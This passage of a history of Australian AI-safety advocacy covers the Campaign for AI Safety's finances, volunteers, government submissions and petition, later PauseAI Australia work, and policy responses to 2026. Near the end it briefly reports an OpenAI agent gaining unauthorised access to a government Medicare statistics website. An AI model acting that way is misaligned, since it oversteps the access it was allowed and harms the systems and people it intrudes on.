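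However, ControlAI was campaigning in London on the same subject, and the campaign acknowledged in its newsletter that ControlAI's effort was bigger. ControlAI had formed that month to stop the summit from endorsing "responsible scaling policies", under which companies keep building larger models as long as they meet safety conditions they set themselves. In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI takes credit for putting AI on British front pages and for a summit communiqué that did not endorse scaling. This is its own account, and the many governments that had to agree on the communiqué had their own reasons. It is therefore hard to tell what ControlAI changed, and impossible to isolate the effect of a few billboards with a similar message.

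### Money and volunteers

The campaign's account held $2,073.24 in May 2023, after contributions from donors and paid subscribers. On 30 June, the end of the Australian financial year, the balance was 37.33 Australian dollars, according to the Campaign for AI Safety (2023).

These balances do not show the campaign's budget. Samoylov wrote in May that running the campaign cost more per week than the account contained. If he meant that literally, either someone was paying bills from outside the account or the campaign was spending money as fast as it arrived. Within about two months of having $37.33 in the bank, it announced the winners of treaty prizes worth $5,500 and published a poll it had commissioned from Roy Morgan. Samoylov himself is an obvious guess for the source of the money, but the campaign showed its financial reports only to paying members, an odd restriction for a group that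 wanted the public's trust. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what any of the advertising cost.

SFBay (2016) reported that San Francisco's transport agency paid $45,000 for three weeks of 15-second road safety messages during radio traffic reports. At that rate, the campaign's whole balance of $2,073 would have lasted less than a day. The money would have bought more in Cairns, which is far cheaper than the Bay Area, and the $37.33 might have covered a few hundred photocopied flyers.

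The campaign's main resource was unpaid work. By June, Jolyn Khoo was writing newsletters with Samoylov, Nayanika Kundu had done the early promotion of the treaty competition, and Miles Tidmarsh and Sue Anne Wong had worked on a response to a British regulator. Unpaid work suits writing and design much better than advertising, because broadcasters and billboard owners expect to be paid.

One reader of the August newsletter thought the campaign might be among the best routes to AI safety in terms of expected value (the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability), though he expected most people on the forum to disagree. It is reasonable to spend a few thousand dollars if doing so improves the odds of human survival even very slightly. But the same reasoning supports any other cheap attempt to improve those odds, so it can't show that billboards were a better use of the money than, say,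 train fares to visit members of parliament.

### After October 2023

The campaign's last known newsletter dates from late October 2023. It gave no sign that the campaign was ending, and the group was still asking for donations. There is no known record of later work, and Samoylov's EA Forum page showed none in March 2026. It is unknown whether the association closed formally, ran out of money or just stopped publishing.

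Protests in Melbourne resumed under PauseAI's name. On Saturday 8 February 2025, two days before governments met in Paris for an AI summit, protesters gathered on the lawn outside the State Library. They complained that the summit's organisers had pushed safety down the agenda, and they wanted Australia to argue for safety there. The event page, PauseAI Australia's *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia (by PauseAI)*, lists 13 attendees, although such pages usually count registrations rather than actual attendance. Newspapers owned by Nine, a large Australian media company, still covered the protest. A small protest can evidently get press coverage when it gives reporters a local angle on a story they are already following.

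Michael Huang spoke to the press for the protesters, which suggests some continuity with 2023, though through a person rather than an organisation. *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, a petition from January 2026, describes PauseAI Australia's co-directors, Michael and Peter, and says that Michael started the effort with the 2025 protest. Samoylov's campaign does not appear in the petition or in the group's own log.

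PauseAI Australia has remained small. It celebrated its 70th newsletter subscriber in January 2026, and the event page for a public talk it advertised that year listed five people as going. In London, by contrast, more than 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February, in what PauseAI (2026) called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. That month, the Australian group pressed its government to raise safety at a summit in India. It counted 70 emails to policymakers and 70 signatures, out of about 2,000 of each across the 15 countries taking part.

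Most of the group's recent work has been face to face. At a festival stall in November 2025, 34 people stopped to talk for more than a minute, and two of them sent in photographs of themselves for a petition. Politicians were more responsive. At a public meeting that month, a volunteer asked Senator David Pocock to sign the Future of Life Institute's statement against building superintelligence, and he agreed. PauseAI Australia said that by the end of the year, that question and its volunteers' emails had prompted five politicians to sign. A signature commits a politician to very little, but the group can trace it to its own work, which cost almost nothing. The campaign's billboards never produced a result that could be traced to them. In April 2026 the group emailed every Liberal member of the federal parliament about existential risk, and it was also looking for someone to design its merchandise.

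## Writing to governments: submissions and a parliamentary petition

The Campaign for AI Safety also made its case directly to governments by answering public consultations, petitioning the Australian parliament and keeping a template letter that supporters could send to politicians. This required little beyond volunteers' time. A PauseAI organiser who had just spoken to Samoylov wrote in an online thread, *Policy Submissions*, that submissions to governments were one of the campaign's core activities and that PauseAI should do something similar.

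### The 2023 consultation

In a public consultation, a government department publishes a paper about a problem and invites anyone to send written answers by a deadline. Officials read the answers, usually publish the ones that aren't confidential, and advise ministers, who then announce what they intend to do. Ministers can ignore even the most popular answer.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened a consultation on 1 June 2023 with its discussion paper "Safe and responsible AI in Australia". In its notice *Responsible AI Australia* (2023), the department asked for views on both voluntary measures and enforceable ones such as laws, and extended the deadline from 26 July to 4 August. The law firm HSF Kramer (2023) reported that the department received more than 500 submissions and published 448 of them.

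*Mind the Gap* (2023), by the law firm Cornwalls, reproduces the department's 20 questions. One was whether "any high-risk AI applications or technologies should be banned completely", so a group that wanted a moratorium could ask for one in its answer. But when the department asked how bans would affect trade, its examples were social scoring and facial recognition, which are both uses of AI. Officials do not seem to have been thinking about a ban on making AI systems more capable.

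The department favoured a risk-based approach, in which the rules get stricter as the possible harm gets worse. It reserved the high-risk label for effects that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", and gave surgical robots and self-driving cars as examples. Human extinction would be irreversible, but several respondents complained that the paper overlooked catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group, said in *Safe and Responsible AI* that it feared the government was disregarding such risks "in pursuit of economic benefit".

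The Campaign for AI Safety very probably answered this consultation. It was working on a submission in July. In early August it told readers that it had spent the past month on Australia, and it no longer listed the consultation among its unfinished work. No copy of the submission has turned up, so its authors, date, recommendations and evidence are unknown. A copy may survive among the department's published responses or on the campaign's website. The campaign's general policy document is not a reliable guide to what the submission said, because campaigners often ask a department for less than they promise their supporters.

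### What others told the department

The Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit that researches AI safety and ethics, submitted *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 26 July 2023). *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* makes the most thorough argument about frontier models of any known submission. One contributor, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, was also a judge in the campaign's treaty competition.

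McCalman and colleagues disliked the department's risk levels. A system may be very likely to discriminate unfairly but very unlikely to spread misinformation, so a single level describes it badly. A safeguard against one harm may also do nothing about the other. They would have left most uses of AI to existing laws and to the regulators who already oversee areas such as medicine and vehicles.

McCalman and colleagues made an exception for frontier models. Developers improve these models largely by using more computing power, and cannot foresee which abilities will appear. They also cannot be sure of finding a dangerous ability before release, because nobody can test every prompt. By this argument, the danger arises during development, before anyone has chosen a use for the model, so the law has to cover development too. Australia already regulates medicines and genetically modified organisms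 this way. McCalman and colleagues also wanted binding international agreements, and pointed to the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

They rejected a ban on all frontier development and proposed instead that developers be required to show that a model posed no danger to the public before releasing it. Taken literally, this could work much like a moratorium, because a strict regulator would approve nothing if tests could not rule out hidden dangerous abilities. Medicines regulators avoid this problem by accepting evidence from trials and tolerating some risk. An AI regulator would have to do the same, and would face the difficult decision of how much risk to tolerate.

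Digital Rights Watch, which campaigns for privacy and other rights online, wanted the government to focus on other issues. Floreani (2023), in *Submission*, asked for a federal human rights charter, reform of the Privacy Act and a ban on real-time facial recognition, and warned against being "distracted by far-future hypothetical scenarios". She also argued that hype about AI, whether hopeful or frightening, serves the companies that sell it. That is a fair suspicion about a company that warns of extinction while advertising its next model, but it fits Samoylov badly, since his moratorium would have stopped those companies from building better models. The worry about distraction is more serious. Reading about extinction may not make the public care less about present harms, but a department has a limited number of staff, and work on frontier models leaves them less time for privacy.

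Even respondents who used the word "moratorium" could mean something quite different from what Samoylov meant. The Australia Institute, a think tank, asked in its *Submission* for a moratorium on the most harmful applications of AI, once the government had drawn up a register of risks.

The known response closest to the campaign's position came from a private individual who had worked on it with AI Safety Melbourne, a local community group. The writer of *Submission to government* (2023) suggested an immediate ban on training any system with more than a set amount of computation. The government could move this ceiling as alignment research progressed, and would also issue permits for advanced systems and seek treaties. A limit on computation is better designed than the limit of 500 million parameters in the campaign's treaty brief. By a common rule of thumb,

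training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of text that a model learns from. A limit on computation therefore catches a small model trained on an enormous amount of text, which a limit on parameters misses.

Good Ancestors, meanwhile, ran workshops to help other people write submissions. According to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), about 50 people had attended by July. About three-quarters of them said they were likely to make a submission, and about 70 per cent said they would have been unlikely to do so otherwise. If three-quarters had followed through, they would have sent about 37 submissions. The government later put private individuals' share of all submissions at about 20 per cent, or about 100. The true number from the workshops was probably lower than 37, because people often don't do what they say they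 will, but the workshops may well have produced a noticeable part of the concern about catastrophe that officials read.

### Submissions elsewhere

The campaign wrote to several other bodies in 2023. Some surviving copies of its newsletters are missing the lists of completed submissions, so it is not always clear what the campaign sent.

| Recipient and subject | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
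| UK Competition and Markets Authority, on foundation models (large general-purpose models) | Not recorded | Sent by early June; Miles Tidmarsh and Sue Anne Wong worked on it |
| US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, request for comment | 12 June | Planned; unclear whether sent |
| UK government, white paper on AI regulation | 21 June | Planned; unclear whether sent |
| South Australian parliament, select committee on AI | Not recorded | Sent by September; Wong worked on it |
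| Canadian industry department, code of practice for generative AI | Not recorded | Sent by late September |
| United Nations, review of global AI governance | 30 September | In preparation in September; probably sent |
| New South Wales parliament, inquiry into AI | 20 October | In preparation in September; probably sent |

The last two are probable because by late October the Campaign for AI Safety had reported making further submissions and had only its own policy document left to update.

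The submissions were a lot of writing for a handful of volunteers, and some went to bodies that were unlikely to support a halt. A competition authority's job is to keep companies competing, while people who fear advanced AI usually want the companies to stop racing one another. Canada was preparing a voluntary code, which is far weaker than a moratorium. The parliamentary inquiries did let the campaign make its case to people who could propose laws, though state parliaments are poorly placed to negotiate a treaty.

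### Petition EN5163

Samoylov also petitioned the House of Representatives. Parliamentary staff were reviewing his petition, EN5163, in early June 2023, and it closed in July with 69 signatures. The surviving newsletters don't reproduce its wording, so its exact request is unknown. The petition met the House's requirements and reached the House on 31 July. The House then referred it to Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, who had 90 days from that date to respond.

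The 90 days ran out on 29 October. No reply from Husic has been found, and the campaign didn't mention one in its last known newsletter, sent at about that time. He may have answered later.

The Australian petition's 69 signatures would not have drawn a government response in Britain, where a petition needs 10,000. The campaign also promoted a British petition, Greg Colbourn's call for a global moratorium, which had 36 signatures in July, 48 by late September and still 48 a month later. The Australian system made it much easier for small groups to get a response, but a minister could easily see how small this group was. A few weeks after the Australian petition closed, the campaign's Roy Morgan poll implied that roughly four million Australians saw a risk of extinction from AI, but hardly any of them can have heard of the petition or cared enough to sign it.

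### Whether the government listened

A government can do what a campaigner asked without having heard of the campaigner. Good evidence of influence would be an official citing the campaign, or the government adopting something that nobody else had requested.

The government's position on frontier AI changed. In July 2023, according to Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, Husic dismissed talk of catastrophic harm as "darkly negative". The group had written him an open letter asking him to recognise catastrophic and existential risks, address them alongside other risks, work on international governance and support safety research. By 17 January 2024, the Australian Government had accepted in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) that existing rules did not sufficiently address the risks of frontier models.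 It promised to consider specific obligations for developing and using these models, and referred to "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI".

This partly addressed complaints that the discussion paper had not covered the issue. Many submissions had asked for preventive rules on frontier models, and Australia had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at the British summit in November, which the government cited repeatedly. The government quoted UNICEF and an insurance technology association, among others, but did not mention the campaign. It listed calls from submissions to ban behavioural manipulation, social scoring and real-time facial recognition, but not to halt frontier development, although at least one respondent had asked for something close to that.

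The government said it would consider mandatory guardrails (legal duties such as testing and transparency) for high-risk uses. In September 2024 it proposed ten guardrails in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. Good Ancestors objected in *Mandatory Guardrails* that one set of duties for every system would regulate some too much and others too little. The government released a voluntary safety standard at the same time, and the Gradient Institute reported that its team had contributed to it. There is no known comparable link between the campaign and an Australian policy.

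The guardrails did not become law. Before the 2025 election, a group of experts urged the next parliament to pass an AI Act. That May, Australians for AI Safety complained in *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) that Husic, who was no longer industry minister, had been slow to act. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws.

The plan did include an Australian AI Safety Institute, for which many people could claim some credit. In 2023 Good Ancestors had asked for an Australian laboratory to assess AI models. In May 2024 Australia and other governments agreed in the Seoul Declaration to "create or expand" AI safety institutes, and Australians for AI Safety reminded a Senate committee of that promise. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) made the economic case, and Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament,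 published *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute*. The Seoul promise alone might explain the decision, but ministers took long enough to make it that the reminders may have helped. The campaign's surviving newsletters contain no request for an institute.

Weatherall (2026) writes in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* that the institute tests new models, helps regulators and works on international governance. Weatherall, a law professor, had contributed to the Gradient Institute's submission three years earlier. The new body is also studying alignment with CSIRO, the national science agency, a modest version of the alignment research that Samoylov wanted governments to fund. The new body's budget is 29.4 million Australian dollars over four years, while Britain allocated its own institute about 460 million in a single spending review.

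Binding rules for frontier developers still seemed distant in early 2026. On 1 April, the Australian Government (2026) responded to a Senate inquiry into AI and compared the technology to electricity. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, a member of the public who had made a submission to the inquiry welcomed the institute but complained that ministers had ignored the two most important kinds of risk, including the misuse of highly capable models.

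Then in June an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, gained unauthorised access to a government website for Medicare statistics. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory safeguards and a new AI safety regulator (*Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, The Straits Times, 2026). White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes the measures as a response to the June breach and reports that they would require frontier developers to assess risks, secure their systems during development as well as deployment, submit to outside evaluation and report incidents. The measures are not yet law, but Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027 and notes that the government has not yet specified the penalties.

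The timing strongly suggests that the breach mattered more than any letter, but submissions may still have influenced how the government responded to it. Independent testing was among the options the government drew up after the 2023 consultation, and the Gradient Institute had argued then for regulating development itself. But the European Union had agreed on rules for general-purpose models by the end of 2023, so Australian officials could have found similar ideas there.

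None of the Australian measures would stop a company from building a more capable system. In September 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety praised "tireless advocacy" for a burst of new proposals in the United States and Europe, but regretted that none of them would prevent or delay superintelligent AI. The rules that Albanese announced three years later would not do so either.
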